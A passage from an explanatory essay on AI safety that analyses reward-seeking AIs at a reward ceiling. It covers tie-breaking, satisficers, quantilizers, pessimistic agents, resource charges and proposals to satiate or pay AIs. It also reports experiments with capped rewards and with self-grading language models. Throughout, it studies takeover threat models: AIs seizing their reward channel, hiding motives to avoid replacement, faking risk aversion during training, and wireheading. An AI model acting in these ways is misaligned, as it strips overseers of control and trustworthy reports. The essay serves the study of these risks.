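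Below that level, however, every sufficiently safe plan scores the same on the ordinary outcomes, so the AI chooses by the tie-breaker, which ranks plans with a smaller chance of loss higher. It would therefore keep adding backups without limit. It would stop only if the extremes had no weight at all, a variant that Buchak mentions without endorsing. With that variant, the AI would be indifferent between a 1 in 20,000 chance of losing everything and no chance, even if removing the danger took no effort.

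The AI is also indifferent between redesigning itself to take tiny probabilities into account and redesigning itself to ignore them, if the two successors would differ only in cases the AI already ignores.

### Ties and rounding

Rounding can produce the same indifference by accident. Computers usually store fractions in double precision, which keeps about 16 significant digits. The largest storable number below 1 is about 1 − 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶, so a computer rounds 1 − 10⁻¹⁷ to exactly 1. In the backup example, where each independent copy has a 1% chance of failing in a year, every plan with nine or more copies would get a score of 1 for the year, and the AI would be indifferent among them.

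Coarser number formats produce ties at much lower probabilities. Neural networks often use 16-bit numbers, and one common format, bfloat16, rounds probabilities above about 0.998 to 1. In that format, the earlier comparison between a 99.9% chance of keeping the reward by staying idle and a 99.95% chance with extra resources would be a tie.

When plans tie, the AI has no reason to prefer doing nothing. A program might take the first of the tied plans on its list, or the last, or choose at random. If a million plans tie and only ten of them involve doing nothing, a random choice leaves the AI idle once in 100,000 times. The AI may also have to choose again at every step. If 999 of every 1,000 tied actions leave people alone and the AI picks at random each time, it has about a 37% chance of leaving them alone throughout 1,000 steps. Theorists rarely say which tied plan the AI chooses, since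 it seldom affects their theorems. Cohen and Hutter state that their paper breaks all ties arbitrarily, and a participant in *Superintelligence 12* called tie-breaking a detail of an optimiser.

Rounding rules out plans with a noticeable risk. A war with a 1% chance of failure scores 0.99, so the AI would choose a plan that scores 1 instead. Quietly taking unguarded resources, or attacking people who have almost no chance of winning, could still tie with doing nothing.

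Designers could add a rule that the AI picks whichever tied plan uses the fewest resources. This would make the AI stop, but only while the ties last. They would disappear if a programmer, or the AI itself, stored the chance of losing the reward instead of the chance of keeping it. Double precision can hold numbers as small as about 10⁻³⁰⁸, so it can distinguish a 10⁻¹⁷ chance of loss from a 10⁻²⁰ chance. An AI that cannot see the benefit of this change might still make it for another reason, such as faster code.

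### Satisficing

A satisficer accepts any option that is good enough instead of looking for the best one, a design based on Herbert Simon's observation about how people choose. An AI built this way would stop because it has enough, however precisely it can calculate.

Bostrom considers two ways to build a satisficing AI. The first puts the tolerance into the goal, for example by asking for between 999,000 and 1,001,000 paperclips instead of exactly a million. This fails as the exact goal does, because the AI can always check its count again. The second puts the tolerance into the decision rule, so that the AI stops searching once it finds a plan with, for example, a 95% chance of success. It might then build one factory and stop. But nothing makes it consider that modest plan first. If the first plan it thinks of is the one that maximises the chance of success, that plan also passes the 95%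 test, and infrastructure profusion follows.

For a reward-seeker, a 95% threshold could mean securing 95% of the value of permanent, certain control. With the formula *V* = 1/(ρ + *h*), this requires a hazard below about 5.3% of the discount rate. An AI that discounts at 1% a year would be satisfied with a hazard of 1 in 1,900 a year, which it might already have without doing anything. At a discount rate of 0.01%, it would need a hazard of 1 in 190,000 a year. Raising the threshold to 99.9% at this lower rate would require a hazard of 1 in 10 million a year, but an unavoidable hazard of 1 in 100,000 a year would limit the AI to 91%. No plan would then meet the threshold, and unless its designers had specified what to do in that case, the AI might search for better plans forever.

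Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argues that a satisficer would be unlikely to stay one. His satisficer is content once its expected utility reaches a certain level. With a target of 9 paperclips, for example, it is content when it is 90% sure of having made ten. It could also reach its target by becoming a maximiser. A maximiser for the same utility function gets at least as much expected utility as a satisficer, except where other agents punish it for being a maximiser. For a self-improving AI, making this small change to its own code might also be easier than carrying out a complicated plan.

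A commenter gave an example in which the satisficer has to become a maximiser. Sally, who wants an expected 9 paperclips, is on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, she is offered 9 but can refuse them and get 10. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so before the toss she expects 8.5, which is below her target. As a maximiser she would hold out for 10, so she would expect 9. She therefore has to rewrite herself before the toss to reach her target.

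The case for a satisficer rewriting itself as a maximiser is weaker at the reward ceiling. A satisficer that already meets its threshold by doing nothing does not need a maximiser, and Armstrong agreed in the comments that one sure of staying above the threshold forever would be content as it is. But becoming a maximiser would also be acceptable to it, so it has no reason to avoid the change. Other commenters noted that a satisficer with several acceptable options needs a tie-breaker, and that it will face ties far more often than a maximiser. One warned that it might build a maximising helper to gather resources, and that the helper could carry on after the satisficer had enough.

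Also requiring that expected utility never again fall below the threshold creates a different problem. Armstrong's commenters pointed out that the AI could meet this requirement by blinding itself or switching itself off, since its estimate could not fall without new information. A reward-seeker that did this would be harmless but unable to defend itself.

The answer also depends on where the threshold enters the formula. One commenter compared an agent that caps its *expected* number of paperclips at 9 with one that caps the *actual* number at 9 and then takes the expectation. A 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips satisfies the first agent, but the second would rather just make 9. The second agent is a maximiser with a bounded utility function, so it would keep its cap through a redesign, but it would also keep counting its paperclips.

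Satisficing can make it easier for an AI to trust its successors. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems facing agents that are part of the world they act on, describes how hard it is for an agent to trust a smarter future self whose actions it can't predict. According to the survey, results so far cover only limited decision procedures, such as satisficers that aim for a threshold. A satisficer can therefore sometimes justify handing over to another satisficer, although this gives it no reason to prefer a satisficer as its successor.

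### Quantilizers

Bostrom's satisficer is dangerous because it could settle on any plan that passes its test. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, a rule that controls which plans the AI considers. Designers choose a base distribution, which gives the probability of each action in ordinary circumstances, such as how likely a human would be to take it. The quantilizer ranks these actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction *q*, weighted by their probability in the base distribution. When *q* is 1, it imitates the base distribution. As *q* shrinks towards zero, it approaches a maximiser that chooses only among actions with nonzero probability in that distribution.

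A quantilizer picks any given action at most 1/*q* times as often as the base distribution does, because it keeps only the top fraction *q* of actions from that distribution and scales up their probabilities. Its expected cost is therefore at most 1/*q* times that of the base distribution, for any cost that cannot be negative. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, gives the examples of a 0.1-quantilizer, for which the limit is 10 times, and a 0.01-quantilizer, for which it is 100 times. If ordinary behaviour includes seizing a power grid once in a million choices, the 0.01-quantilizer would do so at most once in 10,000. The limit of 100 also holds for an AI that draws 100 actions from the base distribution and takes the best, since this makes no action more than 100 times as likely.

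At the reward ceiling, most actions may score the same. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) handles a tie at the cut-off by giving the tied options probability in proportion to their weight in the base distribution. Under that rule, a quantilizer that scored all its options equally would behave exactly like the base distribution, so whether it stopped acquiring resources would depend on what ordinary agents do. People buy spare generators and companies build second data centres, so it might do the same. The rule also makes the AI less likely to reach the ceiling if ordinary agents hardly ever tamper with their reward channels.

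The limit applies to one choice and weakens when the AI chooses repeatedly. Suppose a takeover needs five unusual steps, each of which the base distribution would take once in 1,000 choices. It would take all five in a row once in 10¹⁵ attempts. A 0.01-quantilizer that chooses afresh at every step could take each one up to 10% of the time, and all five up to once in 100,000 attempts. If it quantilized once over complete plans, the limit would be once in 10¹³. MIRI reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* shows how to quantilize over whole policies in decision problems with finitely many states, and gives a polynomial-time algorithm. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies quantilization to agents whose reward signal may be wrong, but leaves open when such an agent could set its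 own threshold instead of having the designers set it.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examined when the guarantee holds, treating the designers' true aim as the reward they wrote down plus a part they left out. If the omitted part can make things arbitrarily worse but better only by a limited amount, quantilization gives the best guaranteed performance. If it can also make things arbitrarily better, only pure imitation has any guarantee. The fear that an AI will harm people fits the first case, provided the base distribution rarely causes that harm.

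Carey also tested the method in three simulated games, training agents on a misleading score. In one, a one-legged hopping robot earned the score by leaning forward, and an ordinary reinforcement learner leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers beat the ordinary learners on the true score in all three games. Compared with plain imitation, the quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 did much better in the hopping game, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two, including pinball, the only game covered by the theoretical guarantee. Each result comes from five training runs on a small task, so the results show that the method can work but not how it would scale.

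Sources disagree on whether a quantilizer would remain one after redesigning itself. *Embedded Agency* points out that it has no special reason to preserve its rule when it improves itself or builds another agent. MIRI answers that maximising may be a good way to satisfice but not to quantilize, because handing decisions to a maximiser could be rare in the base distribution. The two claims are compatible, but the protection comes entirely from the base distribution. If one ordinary action in 1,000 were to run a powerful optimiser, and those actions scored best, a 0.01-quantilizer would choose them 10% of the time. If the base distribution were drawn from software engineers, who run optimisers every day, the figure could be much higher. A reply in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, adds that nobody has settled how to train a quantilizer.

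### Pessimism

Cohen and Hutter define an agent that plans for the worst case. It assigns a probability to each world in a set of possible worlds, and takes the most probable ones until their total probability exceeds a fraction β. It then chooses the plan whose value in the worst of those worlds is highest. At each step, it also draws a world and a model of a mentor, such as a human, at random from its beliefs. If the mentor's expected value in that world exceeds the agent's worst-case value by more than a random margin, the agent lets the mentor choose the action.

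They prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor, and that its chance of asking the mentor falls towards zero. Their main safety theorem is about events that have never happened before. For any such event within a complexity limit fixed in advance, a high enough β makes the chance that the agent is the first to cause it as small as the designers like, even if they can't describe the event. If taking over a reward channel or a power grid is such an event, an agent with a high enough β probably never does it unless its mentor does so first.

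The words "high enough" matter because moderate pessimism can make an AI more aggressive. Suppose an AI is already at its reward ceiling and considers four possible worlds. The table gives the share of its maximum value that it expects to keep in each.

| Possible world | Probability | Stay put | Seize resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody interferes | 60% | 0.99 | 0.999 |
| People retaliate against a seizure | 28% | 0.99 | 0.30 |
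| A hidden rival attacks if the AI stays weak | 9% | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Any seizure ends the reward for good | 3% | 0.99 | 0 |

An ordinary maximiser stays put, since its expected value is 0.92 if it stays and 0.74 if it seizes resources. With β at 80%, the pessimist considers only the first two worlds and also stays put. With β at 95%, it also considers the world with the hidden rival. Its worst case is now 0.20 if it stays and 0.30 if it acts, so it seizes resources. With β at 99%, it considers all four worlds, and its worst case if it acts drops to zero, so it stays put again. The theorem relies on worlds like the fourth, in which the unprecedented act is disastrous.

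An AI that has already seized its reward channel has also set a precedent, and may no longer have a mentor to ask. The protection therefore matters most before the AI reaches maximum reward. The theorem does not directly address an AI redesigning itself, because the formal model assumes the agent follows one policy for its whole life. Rewriting its own code could count as an unprecedented event, but a real system would have to represent it as one. Cohen and Hutter also acknowledge that their agent is intractable in general, and hope that approximations will keep some of its properties.

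### Charges on the use of resources

A more direct approach is to make resources themselves undesirable. Let the AI subtract λ reward-years from its utility for every unit it acquires. If its hazard is *f* + *a*/*R*, as on the slower of the two earlier curves, it does best to stop at

*R* = (√(*a*/λ) − *a*)/(ρ + *f*).

With *a* at 0.001 and a charge of one reward-year per unit, an AI stops at about 3 units if ρ + *f* is 1%, and at about 15,000 if it is 2 in a million. Designers who underestimated the AI's patience would set the charge far too low, and they cannot simply look up a trained system's discount rate.

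Participants in *Superintelligence 12* suggested cruder versions, such as a fixed limit on the energy an AI may use or the matter it may move. One proposed limiting computing steps, energy and physical space while tolerating some remaining uncertainty, but noted that Bostrom discusses similar ideas and still expects constraining the AI to be extremely difficult. Another expected electricity costs to impose a limit, because nobody would keep paying to run a maximiser that never finished. That might stop a company's AI, but not one that had taken over its own power supply.

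Any such penalty depends on how resources are measured, since an AI could leave its own account untouched and have a separate program or a hired firm hold them. It also matters where the penalty is applied. If designers subtract it from the reward signal, it no longer affects an AI that has clamped the signal at its maximum. *Embedded Agency* explains the alternative for goals in general. An agent that wants a high output from a box has a reason to tamper with the box, but if it runs the expected results of each plan through the box before acting, the untampered box gives the plan to tamper a low score. A penalty built into the evaluation of plans in this way would still apply after the AI took control of its reward channel, and the AI would have a reason to build the same penalty into its successors. But an AI with that kind of utility function would no longer want only reward.

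## Offering a satisfiable AI its reward without a fight

An AI that does not yet control its reward channel has to get its reward from the people who do. By Carlsmith's comparison, they can make seizing the channel less attractive by improving the AI's best alternative. One way is satiation, giving the AI enough of what it wants that it has little to gain by taking more.

### Satiating cheap preferences

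Alex Mallen proposes that developers give an AI nearly everything it wants that they can grant with few resources, as long as they don't catch it undermining their control. The proposal appears in *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, published in March 2026 on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. Mallen adds that the policy must not make the AI more ambitious in harmful ways or much less useful.

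Reward-seekers are the main candidates for this offer, because a high score costs developers almost nothing to assign. Some of these AIs might also want developers to carry out the training update that a high reward would normally cause. Developers could compute that update without ever using the resulting model. Mallen estimates that doing this for every output would raise the cost of running the AI by about 70%.

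Developers would find the right payment by experiment:

1. Pick a task like those the AI will do in use, and fix a neutral outcome for when they catch it misbehaving, such as the average reward from the last 10,000 steps of training.
2. Choose a satiation fraction, for example 0.99.
3. Offer the AI a choice between a guaranteed payment, perhaps with a bonus for good work, and a gamble. The gamble has a 99% chance of giving the AI whatever cheap thing it wants most, and otherwise gives it the neutral outcome.
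4. Adjust the payment until the AI is roughly indifferent between the two, then repeat with other tasks.

If the neutral outcome is worth 0 to the AI and the thing it wants most among those developers can easily provide is worth 1, this procedure finds a reward worth about 0.99. If the AI prefers the gamble to every fixed reward, developers can offer it a gamble instead and raise its chance of winning when it does a task well. The offers have to be real, since an AI that expects a trick has no reason to answer truthfully.

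To show the benefit, Mallen retells a scenario by the researcher Ajeya Cotra about a powerful AI called Alex, which wants things like reward and approval. Developers punish Alex whenever they catch it misbehaving, but this only teaches it to be more patient and harder to detect, until it is confident enough to seize control permanently. In Mallen's version, the developers find out what Alex wants and give it the maximum reward after every task in which they don't catch it subverting them. Alex then has almost nothing to gain by taking over and a lot to lose. It also has less reason to hide its motives, and any wish to be helpful may influence its actions more.

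### How good an offer has to be

Suppose developers offer an AI 0.95 of the maximum reward for cooperating, and the AI is 98% sure they will keep their promise. If a broken promise is worth 0, cooperating has an expected value of 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.931. Seizing the reward channel is worth 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, so the AI should try only if its chance of success is above 93.1%. Without the offer, an AI that expected an average reward of 0.6 from its work would try at any chance above 60%.

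Mallen gives the condition in the same form. An AI whose only unintended preferences are easy to satisfy should not attempt a takeover while its chance of success is below the satiation fraction multiplied by its confidence that developers will deliver what they offered. The table shows this threshold for several offers.

| Value of payment | 90% sure of being paid | 98% sure | 99.9% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
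| 0.95 | 85.5% | 93.1% | 94.9% |
| 0.99 | 89.1% | 97.0% | 98.9% |
| 1 | 90.0% | 98.0% | 99.9% |

The developers have to offer more as the AI becomes more capable. If its chance of success rises to 97%, a reward of 0.95 is no longer enough, and they have to raise it to about 0.99. Above 98%, no reward is enough unless the AI also trusts the developers more.

An AI may find it hard to trust developers' promises of payment, because they control almost everything it sees and could have planted its memories of past payments. It might also expect them to stop paying once they no longer need its cooperation. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a paper on a related proposal, recommends that developers build a long record of real payments, reserve a communication channel in which they never make fake offers, and put their promises into public records that are hard to forge. According to the paper,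 capable AIs will probably be good at telling whether the promises are true, which helps developers who do pay.

The calculation so far assumes that every failed attempt leaves the AI with nothing, but developers can withhold the reward only if they notice the attempt. If they notice half of failed attempts, and the AI keeps its reward after the others, the threshold in the example falls from 93.1% to about 87%. If they notice one in ten, it falls to about 57%. Satiation therefore works better alongside AI control, the practice of monitoring and restricting AIs on the assumption that they may be working against their developers. Mallen considers the two complementary.

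An AI can also misjudge its own chances. One that believes it has a 95% chance of success will reject the offer even if its real chance is 20%. Mallen notes that today's AIs often seem overconfident, and that an AI may treat the stated odds of an experimental gamble differently from uncertainty about its own abilities.

### When the promise has to last

An AI that wants its maximal reward to last has to consider how long people will keep providing it. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that the reward ends for good, perhaps because the company fails or replaces the model. With a discount rate of ρ, a yearly reward of 0.95 is then worth 0.95/(ρ + 0.02). Suppose also that a successful seizure would give the AI the full reward, with only a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of losing it.

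| Discount rate per year | Value of human payments, in reward-years | Value of successful seizure | Seize if the chance of success is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.5 | 10,000 | 0.5% |
| 1% | 31.7 | 99.0 | 32% |
| 10% | 7.9 | 10.0 | 79% |
| 100% | 0.93 | 1.00 | 93% |

For the more patient AIs, the main threat to their reward is that people will break their promise, so a bigger payment hardly helps. At a discount rate of 1%, raising the payment from 0.95 to the full reward moves the threshold only from 32% to 34%. To bring it back to 93%, people would have to cut the yearly chance of a broken promise from 2% to about 0.03%, which few institutions could credibly offer.

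Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, also by Mallen, calls the resulting danger "outcome enforcement". Even an AI with modest wants may eventually find that taking over is the most reliable way to get what it wants, because people are unpredictable and may be going through a chaotic shift in power. Mallen finds it hard to imagine that AIs with long-term goals would trust people to keep respecting their interests once people have built far more powerful systems.

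### Why an AI that cares only about the current episode is easier to satisfy

Mallen expects many reward-seekers to be less patient than this. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a family of AIs that want to do well by whatever standard training uses to select them. The classic example wants high reward on the current episode, meaning the set of actions that share a reward with its current action. It doesn't care about reward it would get next year, so people need to keep their promise only until the episode ends.

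Such an AI is also less able to take over. If its episode is to build one piece of software, it will probably receive its reward before it could overpower anyone. Another copy working on a different episode has a different goal, and would report the first copy's misbehaviour if reporting earned it reward. An AI that cares only about the return on a single action has even less opportunity to seize power.

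Developers may also be able to detect such an AI. In what Mallen calls an honest test, they truthfully offer the AI control of its own training process on an isolated computer and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. An AI that cares only about the current episode should accept, even knowing that they may then decide not to deploy it. But it may suspect a trick, and training it to pass the test may simply teach it to distrust such offers.

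These advantages depend on short episodes. If an AI treats its whole deployment as one episode, it has time for a takeover and something to gain from one. Training AIs on their real work could encourage that view, because the reward might then depend on how the whole deployment turned out. Mallen suggests giving AIs smaller tasks, although splitting up a large project would make them less efficient.

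Another member of the family, the influence-seeker, wants the pattern of thinking that produces its behaviour to keep shaping what deployed AIs do. It will give up reward for this, and will hide anything that could lead developers to replace it. Satisfying it could be a burden on developers, who would have to keep using an AI they didn't want. Satiation may even make it more dangerous. Once an influence-seeker has all the influence it can get in the near term, a small interest in long-term influence could become its strongest remaining reason to act.

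If developers can satisfy an AI with few resources, so can their opponents. In the worked example, a rival who promised the full reward would be making a better offer than the developers if the AI were more than 93.1% sure that the rival would deliver it. One AI with ambitious goals could make that promise to many copies that each want only their own reward, and could easily keep it after a successful takeover. Mallen therefore wants developers to make their own continued control look likely and attractive.

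### Paying risk-averse AIs

Reward satisfies only an AI that wants it, but Forethought's proposal is meant to work for AIs with other unintended goals, such as making paperclips. Developers would train an AI to be risk-averse in resources, so that each additional dollar or unit of computing power is worth less to it than the one before. Such an AI would prefer $40 for certain to a 50% chance of $100, even though the gamble is worth $50 on average.

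Forethought recommends the utility function

*u*(*w*) = 1 − e^(−α*w*),

where *w* is the AI's wealth in dollars, including the present value of its future payments, and α sets how risk-averse it is. This is the bounded utility function 1 − e^(−*T*/τ) with dollars in place of years. With α at 0.01, the certain $40 is worth 0.330 and the gamble is worth 0.316. An AI with this function does not take larger risks as it grows richer, and its choices are the same whatever unrelated gambles it faces elsewhere.

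Suppose this AI has a 50% chance of taking over the universe and gets nothing if it fails. The universe can't be worth more than 1 to it, so rebelling is worth at most 0.5. If it thinks there is a 51% chance that people will keep their promise, Forethought calculates that an offer of about $394 is enough for it to cooperate. At a 10% annual discount rate, that is equivalent to about 10 cents a day. A risk-neutral AI with the same chance of success would want more than half the universe. The condition for cooperating has the same form as Mallen's. A payment of about $300 is worth 0.95 to the risk-averse AI, so if it were 98% sure of getting the money, it would rebel only if its chance of success were above 93.1%.

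Developers don't need to set α precisely. If it were 10,000 times smaller, they would need to offer about $3.94 million, or roughly $1,000 a day, which could still be a good price for the work of a very capable AI. But too much risk aversion can lead an AI to steal. An AI choosing between a 51% chance of $394 for cooperating and a 99% chance of stealing $10 would cooperate if α were 0.01 but steal if α were above about 0.07.

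Forethought considered paying AIs in points, a score that developers control, which would be even cheaper. It prefers real resources because an AI that cared about points might also care about paperclips, and might want enough of them to make a takeover worthwhile. Money is also safer for an AI that worries about broken promises, because nobody can take back a payment it has already spent, whereas a stream of reward lasts only as long as somebody supplies it. An offer of reward therefore gives less security to an AI that wants its reward to stay at the maximum for thousands of years.

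### Training for risk aversion

Some of Forethought's training methods are ordinary, such as describing risk aversion in the document that sets out an AI's intended character, or rewarding cautious answers to hypothetical questions. Two others involve real payments. In Resource Lottery Training, an AI chooses between options such as $4 for certain and a 50% chance of $10. Developers reward the choice that fits the utility function, run the gamble, and let the AI decide how to spend its winnings, subject to safety checks. In Payment-Augmented Reinforcement Learning, they pay the AI during its normal training, using a formula that ensures the behavior with the highest expected reward also has the highest expected utility, so the same training makes the AI both more capable and more risk-averse.

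Developers can check whether an AI made the right choice between two gambles far more easily than whether it followed complicated instructions. But they can't safely train it on real opportunities to take over the world. Forethought suggests training with prizes below $1,000 and testing with prizes up to $100,000. It reports that in its initial experiments, risk aversion learned at low stakes carried over substantially, but imperfectly, to astronomically high ones. An AI that already had ambitious goals might also fake risk aversion during training and rebel later.

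*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) found that training a model on a description of its character can make it risk-averse in situations unlike those it trained on. The amount of training text had a far larger effect than anything else the researchers varied. The models were small, with 9 to 31 billion parameters, and the study leaves open whether their preferences are coherent enough for an offered reward to secure their cooperation.

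Larger models are already somewhat risk-averse. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) measured the risk premium, the share of a gamble's average value that a model would give up to avoid the risk. For Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5, it rose from about 5% at the lowest stakes to about 15% at $10 million. For Claude Sonnet 5 it rose from 10% to 24%, and for GPT 5.6 Sol from zero to about 8%. Two smaller models stayed close to risk-neutral. The researchers don't know why the larger models become more cautious as the stakes rise. They suggest that the models may be copying a pattern in human choices, or that alignment training may have made them careful.

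These premiums are far below what the proposal needs. Even the less cautious of Forethought's two example AIs would value a 50% chance of $20 million at about $690,000, a risk premium of 93%. A model that gives up 15% of expected value for certainty would still value a 50% chance of controlling the universe far above any payment its developers could afford.

### Objections and replies

Early readers of Mallen's post disagreed most about whether a satiated AI would still do good work. Some saw no reason why it wouldn't, while others thought this problem would almost certainly make the proposal fail. In theory, a pure reward-seeker should work just as hard for a small bonus as for a large one, since the scale of its reward is arbitrary. But a real AI may have other drives, such as a drive to finish quickly, that take over when there is little reward left to earn. Mallen replies that developers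 can test for this and correct it with a little training. Slacking off would also be some evidence that the AI's reward-seeking was too incoherent to lead to a competent takeover. However, the extra training might teach the AI to care less about the reward it already has, so that this reward would no longer satisfy it.

A more serious objection is that once an AI gets the same reward whatever it does, its other motives decide how it behaves. In Mallen's example, an AI is 90% a reward-seeker and 10% a power-seeker with harmful long-term goals. Once its desire for reward is satisfied, it would act almost entirely as a power-seeker, although it would still be unusually afraid of getting caught. An AI that was 90% a reward-seeker and 10% helpful might become almost entirely helpful. Developers therefore need evidence about an AI's other goals before they satiate it, and this is harder to get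 than evidence that it wants reward.

Developers might try to give an AI an easily satisfied desire in advance. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation*, written mainly by Anders Woodruff with Mallen, proposes teaching an AI early in training to want a high score on its current task. If flawed rewards later encourage cheating, training would strengthen this harmless desire instead of a more dangerous one. When using the AI, developers would tell it that any acceptable behaviour will get the maximum score. The proposal could fail if the AI cheats out of habit, since satisfying its desire would not stop the cheating, or if the desire for a high score displaces its better motives during training.

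A commenter on the idea asked why the desire should be for reward. Developers could instead make an AI want a tungsten cube to stay on a particular person's desk, with a discount rate of about 21% a year, so that half the total value would come from the first three years. This would let them choose directly how patient the AI is. The commenter concluded that an AI would probably come to want reward anyway, and that strengthening this desire would be easier than adding a new one.

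It is also hard to find out what a present-day AI wants. When Mallen offered Claude Opus 4.6 a choice between a charity donation and a 90% chance of whatever cheap thing it wanted most, it reluctantly chose the donation in one conversation and declined to choose in the other. Both times it denied having hidden preferences of the kind Mallen described. Mallen is unsure how much to believe these denials, since an AI might deny wanting reward because it expects people to disapprove. The main procedure therefore relies on choices with real consequences, not on self-reports.

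Some critics say that developers should not deploy an AI with unintended goals. Mallen agrees that preventing such goals should come first, but expects competition to push some companies to deploy anyway. One reader compared satiation to the belief that well-treated subjects never revolt, which the reader thought history had disproved. Mallen's post similarly notes that subjects who oppose a regime may have more time to organise a rebellion once they have enough to eat. The comparison is strongest for an AI that wants power, and much weaker for one that wants only what it is already receiving.

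Neither proposal would restrain an AI that is almost certain it could win. Mallen expects wildly superhuman reward-seekers to be at high risk of taking control whatever people offer them. Forethought expects less powerful AIs, or earlier versions of the same AIs in training, to come first, and hopes to pay them to reveal their goals and help make their successors safe.

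## What trained systems do with capped rewards

Today's trained systems mostly learn from reward by trial and error, and they aren't guaranteed to find the plan that expected-utility calculus would pick. Several experiments give such systems a reward or goal with a fixed limit, and some also let the system raise its reward directly.

### A reward for relieving needs, and a reset action

In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Chase Metoyer trained agents on two puzzles in small grid worlds. In DoorKey, the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal within 640 steps. In KeyCorridor, it must pick up a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball within 270 steps. Solving a puzzle earns a reward close to 1 if the agent is quick and as little as 0.1 if it uses every step.

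Metoyer added a second reward modeled on hunger. The agent has three needs, which are to explore, to grasp objects and to open doors. Each is a number from 0 to 1 that starts at 0.5 and grows slightly at every step. Seeing a new view lowers the need to explore by 0.1, while grasping an object or opening a door sets the matching need to zero. The agent's "drive" is the sum of the squares of the three needs, so it starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. The reward for each step is the drive before the step minus the drive after it.

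No policy can earn more than 0.75 from this reward. If *D*₀ is the drive at the start and *D*ₜ the drive after *t* steps, the rewards over an episode of *T* steps add up to

(*D*₀ − *D*₁) + (*D*₁ − *D*₂) + … + (*D*ₜ₋₁ − *D*ₜ) = *D*₀ − *D*ₜ, with *t* = *T* at the end.

Everything between the first and last terms cancels, and the final drive can't be negative. Metoyer proves that the limit also holds when later reward counts for less.

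In some runs, the agent also had an action that reset all three needs to zero. Using it on the first step gives an immediate reward of about 0.75. Using it again returns only the reward lost since the last reset. For example, if each need grows by 1/160 per step, then 16 steps after a reset each need is 0.1 and the drive is 0.03. The agent has lost 0.03 of reward over those steps, and a second reset returns that amount.

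Metoyer trained the agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method that makes an action more likely when it turns out better than expected. Each run lasted two million steps. In DoorKey, 71 of 80 agents learned to solve the task without the reset action, but only 2 of 80 did with it, starting from the same random seeds. In KeyCorridor, all 20 agents succeeded without the reset action and none of the 20 did with it.

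### Why this was a failure to learn

These agents would have earned more by solving the puzzle. An agent that never solves it earns at most 0.75 in total, however often it resets its needs. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of each puzzle, and at the settings where he had trained agents with the reset action, the best solution he found was worth at least 1.46 on every layout. That solution used the reset once or twice before solving the puzzle. The trained DoorKey agents earned only about 0.7. A calculating agent would have used the reset and then solved the puzzle to get the larger reward.

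The agents did not seem to strongly favor the reset action. They chose among their seven actions almost at random. Pure chance would produce a reset on 14% of steps. In DoorKey, the agents reset on 6% to 10% of steps when their needs grew slowly, and on 19% to 27% when their needs grew faster. They picked up the key in most episodes but opened the door in fewer than one in five. Of the 80 agents, 79 reached the goal at least once, but few learned to do it reliably. Among the 77 that reached it and later failed, only 7 had even partly learned the route.

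Metoyer suggests that a nearly random agent with a reset action already collects almost all of the capped reward. The frequent small rewards for resetting may then mask the rare reward for reaching the goal. He has not tested this explanation.

A small charge for each reset made the agents learn again. The table gives the results for DoorKey with slowly growing needs.

| Charge per reset | Agents that solved DoorKey | Typical share of steps spent resetting |
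|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0% |

On a smaller grid, Metoyer calculated that the best policy stops using the reset once the charge exceeds about 0.011. He had predicted that only about 3 of 20 agents would solve the puzzle at a charge of 0.1, because he expected PPO to keep resetting anyway. The charge made solving the puzzle easier to learn, though it was already the best plan with no charge. By contrast, when an AI calculates its best plan, a charge on resources works by changing which plan is best.

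The needs-based reward was useful as long as the agents could not reset it. In the same DoorKey setting, 20 of 20 agents succeeded with that reward and no reset action, against 11 of 20 with only the reward for solving the puzzle. Even without a reset action, though, some agents whose needs grew faster repeatedly dropped the key and picked it up again to relieve the need to grasp. At one growth rate, 18 of 20 agents did this. This reduced their reward because their other two needs kept building up. In KeyCorridor, agents did the same early in training, but almost all of them stopped.

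The results come from one learning method and two small puzzles. Metoyer made the comparison with the best solutions after the experiments, and those solutions are for an agent that can see the whole grid. The trained agents saw only a 7-by-7 patch, but that can't be the main reason they failed, because agents with the same view usually solved the puzzles when they had no reset action.

### Language models that grade themselves

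In other experiments, raising the reward directly is the best policy. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* begins with a proof about an agent whose reward at each step lies between 0 and 1. The proof assumes that one action, always available, gives a reward of 1 by manipulating the measurement, and that honest work gives at most *r* on average, where *r* is below 1. An agent that manipulates at every step always gets the maximum. Each step of honest work loses at least 1 − *r* on average, or 0.05 if *r* is 0.95, and the agent can't make up the loss later because no step gives more than 1. Manipulation is therefore better at any discount rate.

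Because the manipulating action is always available, this agent faces no hazard and has no use for backups or defences.

To test the prediction, Africa and Ting trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, for 500 rounds on each of three tasks. The tasks were to say whether a film review was positive, do single-digit arithmetic, and summarise a news article in one sentence. In the control condition, an external measure of quality set the reward. In the "honest" condition, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade didn't affect its reward. In the "selfgrade" condition, its own grade was its reward.

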